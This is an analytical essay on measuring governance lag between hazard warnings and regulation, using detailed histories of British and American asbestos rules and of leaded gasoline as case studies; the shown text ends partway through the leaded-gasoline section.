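# What Environmental Early Warnings Imply for Measuring AI Governance Lag

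## What is governance lag, and how is it dated?

Governance lag is the time between credible evidence that something is hazardous and a government rule that deals with it. A hazard here is anything that can cause harm, even if it has not yet done so. Historians have traced this lag for a number of industrial materials, and people now ask about it for artificial intelligence, where the rules are new and experts still disagree about which hazards are real. The hard part of measuring a lag is choosing a date for the evidence and a date for the rule.

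Asbestos in Britain shows how much the choice matters. Asbestos is a fibrous, fireproof mineral whose dust scars the lungs and causes cancer. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, reported that the dust injured people who breathed it. In 1930 two government inspectors, Edward Merewether and C. W. Price, published a report that included the first health study of asbestos workers. In that study, 66% of workers with 20 years or more in the trade had the lung disease asbestosis, and none with less than four years did, as Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos*. The government made its first dust-control rules in 1931 and banned white asbestos, the last type still legal, in 1999.

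| Start date | To the dust rules of 1931 | To the ban of 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Deane's warning, 1898 | 33 years | 101 years |
| Merewether and Price's study, 1930 | 1 year | 69 years |

All four figures are correct. The 1-year figure measures how quickly ministers acted after their own inspectors had surveyed the trade. The 101-year figure measures how long Britain kept using the material after an official first warned about it. A defender of the government could accurately cite the first, and a campaigner the second. A lag therefore means almost nothing without its start date (the day the evidence first reached a chosen strength) and its end point (the government step at which the count ends).

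Subtracting calendar years also introduces error. By the UK Supreme Court's account, Merewether and Price's report came out in March 1930 and the Secretary of State sent out a draft of the rules on 15 September 1931, so the "1 year" lag was at least a year and a half. Deane's remarks appeared in an annual report for 1898 that the government printed in 1899, so they could be dated to either year. A one-year error hardly matters in a lag of 101 years, but it would matter for a hazard regulated within two or three years.

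### The two *Late lessons* reports

The best-known collection of these histories is *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), from the European Environment Agency, a European Union body. David Gee of the agency started the project, and Poul Harremoës, a Danish professor of environmental engineering, chaired a team of seven editors. The report contains 14 case studies, on subjects from overfishing to mad cow disease. Many contributors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on ozone-depleting chemicals, and Peter Infante, who ran the first cohort study of workers exposed to benzene, wrote the one on benzene. The editors disclosed this. The contributors therefore knew their cases very well, but some were dating warnings they had helped to give.

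The European Environment Agency asked every author the same four questions:

1. When was the first credible scientific early warning of potential harm?
2. What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, to reduce the risk, and when?
3. What did those actions or inactions cost, what benefits did they bring, and to whom?
4. What lessons could help with future decisions?

The answers to the first two questions provide the information needed to calculate a governance lag. But each author had to judge what "credible" means, and the second question covers the main actions without specifying which one marks the end of the lag. A reader can therefore calculate many different lags from the resulting 14 chronologies. The editors did not calculate an average, which would have meant little because all 14 hazards turned out to be real. They said only that the gap between spotting a problem and acting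 effectively on it was years or decades in many cases, and more than a century in some.

The European Environment Agency published a second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* in 2013. It has 750 pages and 20 new case studies, according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*. The new subjects include leaded petrol, vinyl chloride, tobacco smoke and the insecticide DDT, as well as some whose outcomes were not yet known, such as mobile phones and nanotechnology. The second volume also analyses false alarms, which the first did not. Its authors worked from seven structuring questions instead of four, so the dates in the two volumes were not based on identical instructions.

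### Choosing the start date

How strong must evidence be before the clock starts? In the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws the 2001 cases together, the editors describe a ladder of levels of proof that could justify action. From weakest to strongest, with their examples:

- **Scientifically based suspicion.** A Swedish chemicals law of 1973 let regulators take precautions on this much.
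- **Reasonable grounds for concern.** The European Commission used this standard in its policy paper on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act before they have strong proof of harm.
- **Balance of evidence.** The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change worked at this level in 1995 and 2001.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt.** Criminal courts require it. So did the Swedish law, when a manufacturer wanted to show that a chemical was safe.

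So the same statute used the bottom rung for regulators who wanted to restrict a chemical and the top rung for companies that wanted to sell it. Science alone does not settle which rung to use. The European Environment Agency calls the choice a political decision because it changes whom a mistake harms and how much.

In a study of lags, the choice of evidence threshold fixes the start date. In its preface, the agency treats Deane's 1898 report as the first clear and credible warning about asbestos. Merewether, writing in 1933, thought that evidence from about 1910 and 1911, including experiments with dust on rats, had given reasonable grounds for suspicion. The historian Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late*, argued that no compelling medical or scientific evidence existed until the late 1920s. Measured to the 1931 rules, the lags are 33 years, about 20 years and a few years, respectively.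 Much of this disagreement is about the threshold and would shrink if everyone stated theirs. Some would remain, because Bartrip also thinks later historians read more into the early reports than officials could have at the time.

A threshold must also apply to a specific claim. In 1924 the pathologist William Cooke testified at the inquest on Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of a Rochdale asbestos factory. Bartrip reports that Cooke said asbestos particles were "beyond reasonable doubt" the primary cause of the scarring in her lungs, and so of her death. His testimony reached the top rung of the ladder, but only for a claim about one woman. The factory inspectors began investigating whether asbestos work in general caused the disease only in 1928.

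Raising the threshold can only move the start date later, which makes the lag look shorter even though no government has acted faster. The effect is large where latency, the time between exposure and visible harm, is long. Gee and Greenberg describe a study of American insulation workers by the physician Irving Selikoff, in which the excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up. Dating the lag from statistical proof leaves out those 25 years.

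The European Environment Agency's 2001 report also separates three states of knowledge that people tend to lump together as "uncertainty". Under *risk*, people know what the harm would be and can put a probability on it, as with asbestos disease since 1965. Under *uncertainty*, they know what the harm would be but have no sound basis for a probability, as with antibiotics in animal feed, which may breed resistant infections in people. Under *ignorance*, no one has thought of the harm, as was true before 1974 of the ozone damage caused by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigeration and aerosols.

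A governance lag can begin under risk or uncertainty, but not under ignorance, because there is not yet any evidence to put a date on. The CFC industry started in the 1930s, but the four decades of ignorance before 1974 don't count toward its governance lag, regardless of how much gas escaped. The editors distinguish ignorance across all of society from cases where the knowledge exists but hasn't reached the people who decide, which the European Environment Agency calls institutional ignorance. Time spent in institutional ignorance should count, because slow communication inside a government is part of what a governance lag should measure.

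The same table of examples shows that one substance can pose several hazards, each with its own start date. The agency counts mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, as an unknown effect of asbestos before 1959. By then the rules on asbestosis were 28 years old. The lag for mesothelioma, from 1959 to the 1999 ban, is 40 years, which is not listed with the asbestos dates in the table at the top of this section.

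### Choosing the end point

Governments rarely deal with a hazard in one step. The candidates for an end point, in the order in which one would expect them, are these:

1. **Guidance.** Officials advise or press firms to change, without a specific rule behind them. British inspectors were pressing asbestos factories to install exhaust ventilation by about 1911.
2. **Law passed.** A legislature adopts a law, or a minister signs regulations.
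3. **Law in force.** The duties begin to bind.
4. **First enforcement.** An authority prosecutes or penalises someone.
5. **Fall in exposure.** People actually come into contact with less of the hazard.

Britain replaced its 1931 asbestos rules in 1969, and the new regulations show how far apart the middle three steps can be. In Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament, the minister Harold Walker said the regulations came into operation in May 1970. His list of prosecutions, also printed in Hansard, begins with a hearing on 10 November 1971, at which a building-materials firm received a £25 penalty. The lag for this one set of regulations could therefore be measured to any of three end points, spread over about two years.

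For the 1931 rules, the spread is far wider, and its exact size is unknown. Gee and Greenberg count only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Walker's answer in Hansard (1974) makes even that count doubtful, because it reports that two firms faced charges between 1964 and 1970 and that the department had no records of earlier cases. The first enforcement may have come in the 1930s or more than thirty years later. Although 1931 is the easiest date to look up, it is a weak end point for a lag meant to show when workers gained some protection.

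The date of the ban is also imprecise. The government decided on it in 1998. A minister signed *The Asbestos (Prohibitions) (Amendment) Regulations 1999* on 24 August 1999, and they took effect on 24 November. Exemptions for particular products expired between 2001 and 2005, but the one for diaphragms in existing chlor-alkali plants had no expiry date.

The five steps also do not always come in order. Gee and Greenberg note that asbestos imports into the European Union stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980 and had fallen to 100,000 tonnes by 1993. The Union banned all forms of asbestos in 1999. Imports are only a rough guide to exposure, since asbestos already in buildings stays there, but most of the fall in new supply clearly preceded the ban. Earlier, narrower rules may have caused some of that fall, as may publicity, lawsuits and cheaper substitutes. Of the five end points, exposure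 is the closest to what people care about but the hardest to credit to a government. The date a law takes force is easier to credit to a government but further from what people care about, which is a reason to report more than one end point for the same hazard.

### Two older ideas behind the term

Legal scholars have long worried about the *pacing problem*. They argue that technology develops faster and faster while legislatures are gridlocked, agencies take longer over each regulation and courts remain slow. As a result, some activities fall under rules that no longer fit them, and others have no oversight. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) objects to describing this as a race, because that assumes the progress of law and technology can be measured on the same scale. It sorts the complaints into four kinds: a new activity may need a special law, existing law may be unclear about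 it, existing law may cover too much or too little, or the reason for an old rule may have disappeared. Only the first kind resembles governance lag. Many inventions need no legal response, and the article gives the electric can opener as an example. If lag were measured from a technology's arrival, the can opener would have a lag that grew every year. Governance lag avoids this problem because it is measured from evidence of a hazard.

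David Collingridge described what is now called the *Collingridge dilemma* in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still steer it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it and change is expensive. The European Environment Agency's 2001 chapter describes both halves of the dilemma without naming it. The editors cite work arguing that people can learn the full consequences of an innovation only by using society as the laboratory, and they warn that technologies tend to lock in to one form early, sometimes by chance, which raises the cost of switching. The dilemma is a reason to be wary of strict evidence thresholds, which make a lag look short by dating its start to when the product is already harder to remove. Even the earliest start date for asbestos is late in this respect. Large-scale mining began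 in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years, at about the time Deane wrote her report, manufacturers had developed more than 100 asbestos products.

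## Why did asbestos take a century to ban?

Britain dealt with one asbestos disease in one kind of workplace fairly quickly once officials had studied it. Most of the century between Deane's report and the ban was spent getting officials to do that study, and then learning that the resulting rules protected too few workers from too few diseases.

### The warnings before 1928

In 1898 Deane and the Chief Lady Inspector, Adelaide Anderson, visited an asbestos works with no ventilation. Workers sifted, mixed and carded the fibre (combed it for spinning), often by hand where a machine could have reduced the dust. Asbestos was one of four dusty trades they described that year, and historians dispute whether anyone at the time took the asbestos passage as a warning. Deane saw why the harm would be hard to prove. She wrote, in a passage that Gee and Greenberg quote, that every unhealthy trade has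 some old workers who seem to thrive on it. Only comparative death rates could show whether the work was harmful, and inspectors had no time to collect them.

A year later Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a 33-year-old man with lung disease who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said he was the only survivor of ten people in his first workroom, and the others had died at about thirty. Murray repeated this in 1906 to a government inquiry on compensation for industrial diseases. He added that factories now took considerable care to control dust, so new cases were less likely. The committee left asbestos off its list. Nobody checked the man's story, although this would have required tracing only nine people. That year a French factory inspector named Auribault reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work and included designs for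 catching the dust at the machine. His report also had little effect.

British inspectors looked at the industry again in 1910 and 1911 and found no serious hazard. Professor J. M. Beattie of Sheffield University then tested the dust on animals for them and found that it caused mild lung scarring. Merewether and Price (1930), in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression*, date these experiments to 1912 and describe guinea pigs, whereas Gee and Greenberg date them to 1911 and describe rats. Another inquiry in 1917 found nothing new, and the department did not publish it. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they assumed the work was harmful. The insurers had their own money at stake, and they acted on much weaker evidence than the British inspectors required.

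In 1922 Nellie Kershaw's doctor, Walter Joss, who said he saw 10 to 12 cases of "asbestos poisoning" a year, diagnosed her with it. At the inquest in 1924 the pathologist, Cooke, blamed asbestos for her death, but she also had tuberculosis, which Merewether and Price thought weakened the case. They wrote that before 1928 the Factory Department knew of only two deaths that experts had linked to asbestos, those of Murray's patient and Kershaw. So one family doctor in Rochdale believed he was seeing several times more cases each year than the total number of deaths known to the responsible department. The department's lack of knowledge was institutional ignorance, so the time lost to it counts toward the lag.

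In February 1928, Glasgow's medical officer of health told the department about an asbestos worker in hospital with badly scarred lungs but no tuberculosis. Doctors could rule out the other usual causes, which made the case clearer than earlier ones and finally prompted the department to begin an inquiry the next month.

### The study of 1930

Merewether, the doctor of the pair, examined 374 of the roughly 2,200 people in Britain whose daily work exposed them to pure or nearly pure asbestos. He left out people who handled mixed dusts so that he could isolate the effect of asbestos. He took work histories, examined chests and sent 133 people for X-rays. He then dropped 11 people whose earlier jobs, such as quarrying or coal mining, might have damaged their lungs. He found definite asbestosis in 95 (26%) of the remaining 363. Another 21 had early signs, but he did not count them as cases.

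| Years in the trade | Workers examined | With asbestosis | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

The figure in the last row differs from the 66% that Gee and Greenberg give. They probably took theirs from the wrong table, since Merewether's next table has a rate of 65.9% for workers aged 40 to 49. The true figure is worse, though it is based on only 21 people.

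Merewether chose the longest-serving workers in each factory, so the overall rate of 26% overstates how common the disease was. He put the corrected rate at rather less than 1 in 8 across these parts of the industry. But with one exception, he examined only people who were at work that day. He heard of a number of former workers who were at home or in sanatoria with chest complaints, and leaving them out lowered the rate by an unknown amount.

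Merewether was still hopeful. Spinners worked in less dust than most other workers, had the lowest rate of disease and took longer to develop it. He inferred that factories could keep the full disease from developing within a working lifetime if they got dust below the level found in spinning. He expected energetic measures to greatly reduce asbestosis within about ten years.

### What the 1931 rules covered

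The Factory Department went to the manufacturers first. A committee of two inspectors and three industry representatives spent the second half of 1930 working out which processes needed exhaust ventilation. According to Bartrip, its "dust datum" was the dust from one method of spinning, done without exhaust ventilation but in good general conditions, and the committee decided that only dustier processes needed special measures.

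This was looser than Merewether's advice, because the committee accepted dust at the level found in spinning and he wanted it lower. Well-run spinning may have been cleaner than the average he had studied, but his figures showed a high rate of disease even among spinners from about their 15th year of work, and Kershaw had worked in a spinning room.

The rules came into force on 1 March 1932, with some sections following six or twelve months later. Twelve of the 17 regulations put duties on employers, chiefly to suppress dust with exhaust ventilation or to supply breathing apparatus. The other five put duties on workers. The rules applied to factories and workshops that handled asbestos, but not to occasional or intermittent exposure or to any work on board ships.

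Officials knew they were leaving out the workers who installed asbestos. Price, the engineer, had described contractors whose large outdoor staffs insulated boilers and pipes, often on ships. The unions asked for compulsory exhaust ventilation when ships were refitted, but the department rejected this as impractical. The rules therefore gave some protection to people who made asbestos products but very little to those who installed them.

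Enforcement was weak too, if Gee and Greenberg's count of two prosecutions by 1968 is even roughly right.

Bartrip argues that the rules worked inside the factories. The Factory Inspectorate recorded 18 asbestosis deaths in 1957, twice the number in 1931, while the amount of raw asbestos kept in Britain had grown about sevenfold. This comparison overstates the rules' effect because asbestosis develops slowly, and many of the people who died in 1957 had breathed the dust years earlier, when factories handled much less asbestos. Bartrip's better evidence comes from the epidemiologist Richard Doll, who found in 1955 that asbestosis became less common as the time workers had spent in the old conditions fell. The rules probably made factories safer, but in *Rejoinder* Bartrip agrees with critics that, in hindsight, the rules covered too few processes and people and set too lax a standard for dust.

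### Cancer as a second clock

Evidence that asbestos also caused cancer built up mostly after the 1931 rules on asbestosis.

Doctors in the United States, Britain and Germany reported lung cancers in asbestos workers during the 1930s and 1940s. The German authorities accepted in 1938 that asbestos was the cause and began to compensate victims in 1943. By the 1940s the leading asbestos firms knew of an unusual rise in lung cancer deaths among their workers, according to *Protecting the Workers* (Tweedale and Hansen, 1998). Of 365 people recorded in British government files as dying with asbestosis between 1924 and 1955, 65 also had cancer of the lung or its lining (Selikoff, 1964). But this count had no comparison group, and some researchers still thought it was not enough to show a raised risk.

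Turner Brothers, the Rochdale firm where Kershaw had worked, asked Doll to study deaths among its employees. His 1955 study found that those exposed for 20 years or more had ten times the risk of lung cancer expected in the general population. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it anyway. Three investigations inside the company had found no lung cancer problem, but the company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". The government took another 30 years to accept lung cancer from asbestos for compensation, and then only in people who also had asbestosis. This was partly because smoking was raising lung cancer rates everywhere, which made the contribution of asbestos harder to see. Smoking also multiplies the danger of asbestos. Later research found that asbestos alone raised the risk of lung cancer about fivefold, smoking alone tenfold, and the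 two together more than fiftyfold.

Mesothelioma was easier to trace because it is so rare. *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) described 33 South African cases, all but one with probable exposure to blue asbestos. Gee and Greenberg report 47 cases, 45 of them with exposure, which may include cases found later. Many of these people had never worked in the industry, and some had played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough, and the cancer appeared about 40 years later on average. A dust rule meant for people with long factory careers could do little to prevent these cases.

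In the United States, Selikoff then studied the kind of workers British officials had left out. An asbestos manufacturer refused him access to its records, so he used trade union records to find insulation workers. Of 392 with at least 20 years of exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and their lung cancer rate was seven times normal. In London, Newhouse and Thompson searched one hospital's pathology records and found 76 mesothelioma cases. Over half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. Of the others, a third had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

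### The latency lacuna

Gee and Greenberg use the term *latency lacuna* for a gap in the evidence that appears whenever a disease develops slowly and working conditions keep changing. The disease doctors see today reflects the dust people breathed decades ago.

If a factory cut its dust in 1935, no study could test the new conditions until the late 1950s, because lung cancer takes 20 to 25 years to appear. If cancers then turned up, the managers could correctly reply that dust had fallen again since 1935 and that the results applied to conditions that no longer existed. Testing the dust levels of the late 1950s would mean waiting until about 1980, when the managers could give the same reply.

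Murray's remark to the 1906 inquiry, that factories were now taking trouble over dust, was an early version of this. A later one came in October 1964, at the New York conference where Selikoff and Newhouse presented their findings. Turner Brothers' doctor, John Knox, and his colleagues reported on workers from the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory, and thought it possible that the danger to life there had been "completely eliminated". Neither Selikoff nor the Factory Department found such a fall in disease, mainly because they also counted people who used asbestos outside the regulated areas.

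Knox could have been right about the conditions in those rooms, since lower doses do less harm. But a government that waits for proof about present conditions will always get it too late. Measuring a governance lag raises the same problem. If the lag is counted from proof that current exposures are dangerous, each improvement in conditions delays the start date by decades. Counting from evidence that the substance causes the disease avoids this.

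### From dust limits to a ban

The new British rules of 1969 set a limit of 2 million fibres per cubic metre of air, which did not take cancer into account. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that about one worker in ten would get asbestosis at that level. Press and television coverage kept up the pressure, and an official report criticised inspectors for failing to enforce the old rules at a factory in Yorkshire. The government appointed an inquiry, the Simpson Committee, in 1976. In 1979 the committee recommended halving the limit for white asbestos and banning blue asbestos, which the industry had already withdrawn.

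The government acted on these recommendations only after a television documentary in 1982. It featured Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked at the same Yorkshire factory for a few months. By 1984 the limit for white asbestos had fallen to 0.5 million fibres, a quarter of the 1969 figure.

White asbestos stayed legal longest partly because scientists disagreed about how dangerous it was compared with the other types. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, had concluded by 1986 that all three types cause cancer. Asbestos also had benefits, for example in fireproofing and brakes, and *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that it could save more lives than it endangered.

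That argument was stronger in 1931 than in the 1970s. In 1931 Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector who was by then advising the unions, believed that no suitable alternative existed. He was willing to support bans, and had resigned from government over its refusal to ban lead paint. By the 1970s there were substitutes for most uses, and some American oil refineries had been using mineral wool since the 1940s. Gee and Greenberg blame the slow switch on industry cartels and on a price for asbestos that left out the cost of disease. A ban in 1931 would have meant going without a material that few people knew how to replace. That was much less true by 1975, so the last 25 years of the lag are the hardest to defend.

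A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. Greenpeace was campaigning on such issues, so the figure warrants some caution, but asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so people continue to fall ill long after a ban.

### The United States

The United States also had early warnings, including the insurers' refusals and a 1927 compensation claim from a foreman in the weaving department of a Massachusetts asbestos plant. The claim was the country's first official one, according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not ban most asbestos products until 1989, when it did so under the Toxic Substances Control Act.

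In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out the EPA's asbestos ban. The judges held that the agency lacked substantial evidence and had not properly considered less burdensome alternatives. On the second ground, an agency could have overwhelming evidence of a hazard and still lose because it had not done enough work on milder remedies. Gelman (2026) writes in *Asbestos at Fifth Circuit* that the ruling effectively froze federal asbestos regulation for roughly 35 years.

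Congress gave the EPA new authority in 2016, and in March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos. The rule covers diaphragms used to make chlorine, sheet gaskets, oilfield brake blocks and replacement vehicle brakes, among other products, with phase-out periods ranging from months to years. In 2025 the Trump administration moved to reconsider the rule, but that July the EPA told the court it did not intend to propose changes "at this time", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*.

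Chemical manufacturers had meanwhile sued to weaken the rule, and the steelworkers' union and public health groups to strengthen it. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge because none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that gave them the right to sue (Engelhardt 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*). The manufacturers had addressed standing in little more than a sentence, and the union in a footnote.

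The 2024 rule therefore stands as written. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) calls it the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal. Its legal footing is less secure than this suggests, because the judges did not consider whether the EPA had justified the ban. Engelhardt notes that another panel of the same court struck down a similar EPA rule on its merits earlier in 2026. The rule also does not apply to asbestos in existing buildings, and chlorine plants are still phasing asbestos out.

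### The lags by start date and end point

For the British rows below, the first end point is 1 March 1932, when the dust rules came into force, and the second is the 1999 ban. The start date for the cancer rows is open to dispute. Wagner's evidence concerned blue asbestos, which British industry had given up by 1979, so someone defending the government over white asbestos could measure the lag from the international agency's 1986 conclusion, which would cut it to 13 years. Doll's result is harder to dismiss, because it came from a British factory and was published 44 years before the ban.

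| Start date | To the first rule | To the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Deane's report, 1898 | 34 years | 101 years |
| Murray's evidence, 1906 | 26 years | 93 years |
| Kershaw inquest, 1924 | 8 years | 75 years |
| Merewether and Price, 1930 | 2 years | 69 years |
| Doll on lung cancer, 1955 | Rules already in force | 44 years |
| Wagner and colleagues on mesothelioma, 1960 | Rules already in force | 39 years |
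| All three types judged carcinogenic, 1986 | Rules already in force | 13 years |
| United States: Selikoff, 1964 | 25 years, to the 1989 ban that the court struck down | 60 years, to the 2024 chrysotile rule |

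## Why did leaded gasoline outlast its first warnings by decades?

American officials held a national conference on leaded gasoline only 27 months after it went on sale, while British officials took thirty years to begin a proper study of asbestos. Yet American drivers could still buy leaded gasoline 70 years after the conference. Everyone there knew that lead was a poison, but they disagreed about whether the small amount in car exhaust could hurt the public and who had the burden of proof. The government asked for proof of harm and left the research to the manufacturers.

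### Why lead beat ethanol

An engine gets more power from its fuel if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air more before burning it. "Knocking", which happens when the mixture ignites too early, limits how much the engine can compress it. In December 1921 a General Motors (GM) team under the engineer Thomas Midgley found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of gasoline stopped the knocking, at a cost of a penny per gallon.

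Other additives also worked. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), blending in 10–20% ethanol had the same effect as lead, and the Commerce Department reported in May 1925 that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used such blends. Midgley himself drove to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on a 30% alcohol blend and praised it there. The drawback was that alcohol made from farm waste was estimated to cost about two dollars a gallon, but in 1925 Ford, GM's rival, put the cost of alcohol at 10 to 20 cents. Because these estimates differ by a factor of 10 to 20, it is hard to say what doing without lead would have cost.

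Lead was the more profitable choice for GM. In 1923 Midgley calculated that it could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and earn three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. GM, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell tetraethyl lead, and kept the word "lead" out of the name and the advertising. By April 1925 Midgley was telling chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. Kovarik calls this deceit, and Midgley's earlier statements support the charge. A few grams of lead were much easier to supply than enough alcohol to replace a tenth of the country's gasoline, but that made lead the most convenient option, not the only one.

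Ethyl then used its position to keep competitors out. According to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, at least 70% of American gasoline contained Ethyl's additive by the mid-1930s, and the company refused to let dealers wholesale it if they cut prices or put alcohol in their other fuels. The courts ordered Ethyl to stop, but the Supreme Court did not rule until 1940, after the main American alcohol blend, Agrol, had failed.

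### The refinery deaths

The first warnings came before leaded gasoline went on sale. In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The official whose division could have tested this objected that a study might take a year and suggested relying on industry for data. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont's chairman about the danger to the public, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. The fuel went on sale in February 1923.

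These letters were private. The public learned of the problem in October 1924, when five of the 49 people making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died within days. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*. Workers had also died at DuPont and GM plants. Historians' counts of the deaths at the three companies range from at least 11 to 19.

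New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline soon after the Bayway deaths, but the bans did not last. New York City's was among the longest, at a little over three years. If the governance lag is measured to the first local ban, it is very short and leaves out the seven decades of sales that followed, so a study has to check whether a rule survived.

The day after the fifth death, the federal Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that found little danger from exhaust. GM had paid for the work, and the contract let Ethyl approve any paper before publication. Harvard scientists called the report inadequate. Critics objected that the experiments used too few animals for too short a time, in cages so well ventilated that lead dust could not build up.

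### The conference of 1925 and the report of 1926

Cumming brought the two sides together in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. Rosner and Markowitz place his warning at the conference, but *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* traces it to a speech a month earlier. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, pointed out that inspectors could control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country.

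Henderson and Hamilton wanted the companies to prove the fuel safe. Most of the public health officials thought it unfair to ban it without proof of harm. The president of the American Public Health Association said city health statistics gave no grounds for a ban. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of sales should have been long enough for poisonings to appear. Few people knew that he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. Their reasoning was weak for a poison that builds up in the body over years, as Cumming himself had described lead in 1922, though it would have been sound for one that acts quickly.

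The meeting lasted less than seven hours, although many had expected it to run for several days and cover alternatives to lead. Ethyl suspended sales, and Cumming appointed a committee of medical experts. The study for the committee compared 77 drivers and 57 garage workers who used leaded gasoline with 36 drivers and 21 garage workers who did not. It also included 61 people from two factories with heavy lead dust. It found some damage to red blood cells but no outward signs of lead poisoning.

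In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that the government regulated the fuel. It acknowledged that the drivers in its study had used the fuel for only about two years and that the study included no children. It warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further research. The committee based its estimate of lead in street air on an Ethyl test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine, and measurements in the 1960s showed that the estimate was far too low.

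Officials allowed leaded gasoline to be sold but neglected the conditions attached to its approval. The Public Health Service recommended a limit on the additive, which Ethyl readily accepted, but never carried out the research that was among those conditions.

### Kehoe and the missing control group

For about forty years, most evidence on leaded gasoline came from Robert Kehoe, who was Ethyl's medical director and ran a Cincinnati laboratory founded and funded by the industry. He first compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant. Both groups had lead in their bodies, and he concluded that its presence alone was not a sign of poisoning. Critics replied that everyone in the plant had probably breathed the fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City and found lead in their bodies, food and utensils.

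He drew four conclusions:

1. Absorbing some lead is natural.
2. The body has ways of coping with it.
3. Lead is harmless below a certain threshold.
4. The public's exposure is far below that threshold.

Kehoe based the threshold on experiments in which he gave volunteers measured doses of lead, sometimes for years. He concluded that adults showed noticeable symptoms at 80 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) of blood, but this did not show whether a smaller dose would slow a child's learning. The Mexican farmers were not evidence that lead was natural either, because they ate from utensils that contained it. Comparing people who have all absorbed extra lead hides much of its effect.

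Limited measurement technology also accounts for some of the delay. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, most laboratories could not measure small quantities of lead until the late 1960s or early 1970s. Even so, the government could have started monitoring exposed people in 1926, as its own committee had asked.

Henderson complained in 1925 that the authorities would not prohibit anything until it had killed a number of people. Under that rule, sales of leaded gasoline could continue because no one had proved that it harmed the public, and no one was likely to prove it because only the fuel's sellers were paying for research. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission even ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl gasoline, on the ground that it was "entirely safe" for the public.

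### Patterson's argument of 1965

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged Kehoe after working on a different problem. He was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, clothing and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He developed very clean methods to keep it out, and realised that earlier researchers had mistaken this contamination for the natural background level of lead.

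In a 1965 paper, Patterson argued that scientists should call modern lead levels "typical" instead of "normal", and keep "natural" for levels before human pollution. He estimated that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Needleman and Gee report his figure for people as 100 times the natural level in one passage and 600 times in another. Either figure defeats Kehoe's argument, because farmers and factory workers could all be far above the natural level.

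Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that it could be "faced and demolished". Both men testified to a Senate committee in 1966. Patterson said that natural processes moved about 10,000 tonnes of lead a year, while industry and cars released millions. He soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

Patterson measured lead exposure but inferred the harm, as he had no study of people who were ill at typical levels. On the European Environment Agency's scale of proof, Henderson had a scientifically based suspicion in 1925, and Patterson later raised the case to reasonable grounds for concern. Either man's warning is therefore a defensible start date for measuring the lag, depending on the level of proof required.

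### The catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three exhaust pollutants by 90%, but lead was not among them. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, planned to meet the target with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust by passing it over platinum. Because lead ruins the platinum, the EPA issued a rule on unleaded fuel in January 1973. Judge Wright, in a case the oil companies brought, described the rule as requiring widespread sale of at least one unleaded grade and barring leaded fuel from cars with converters.

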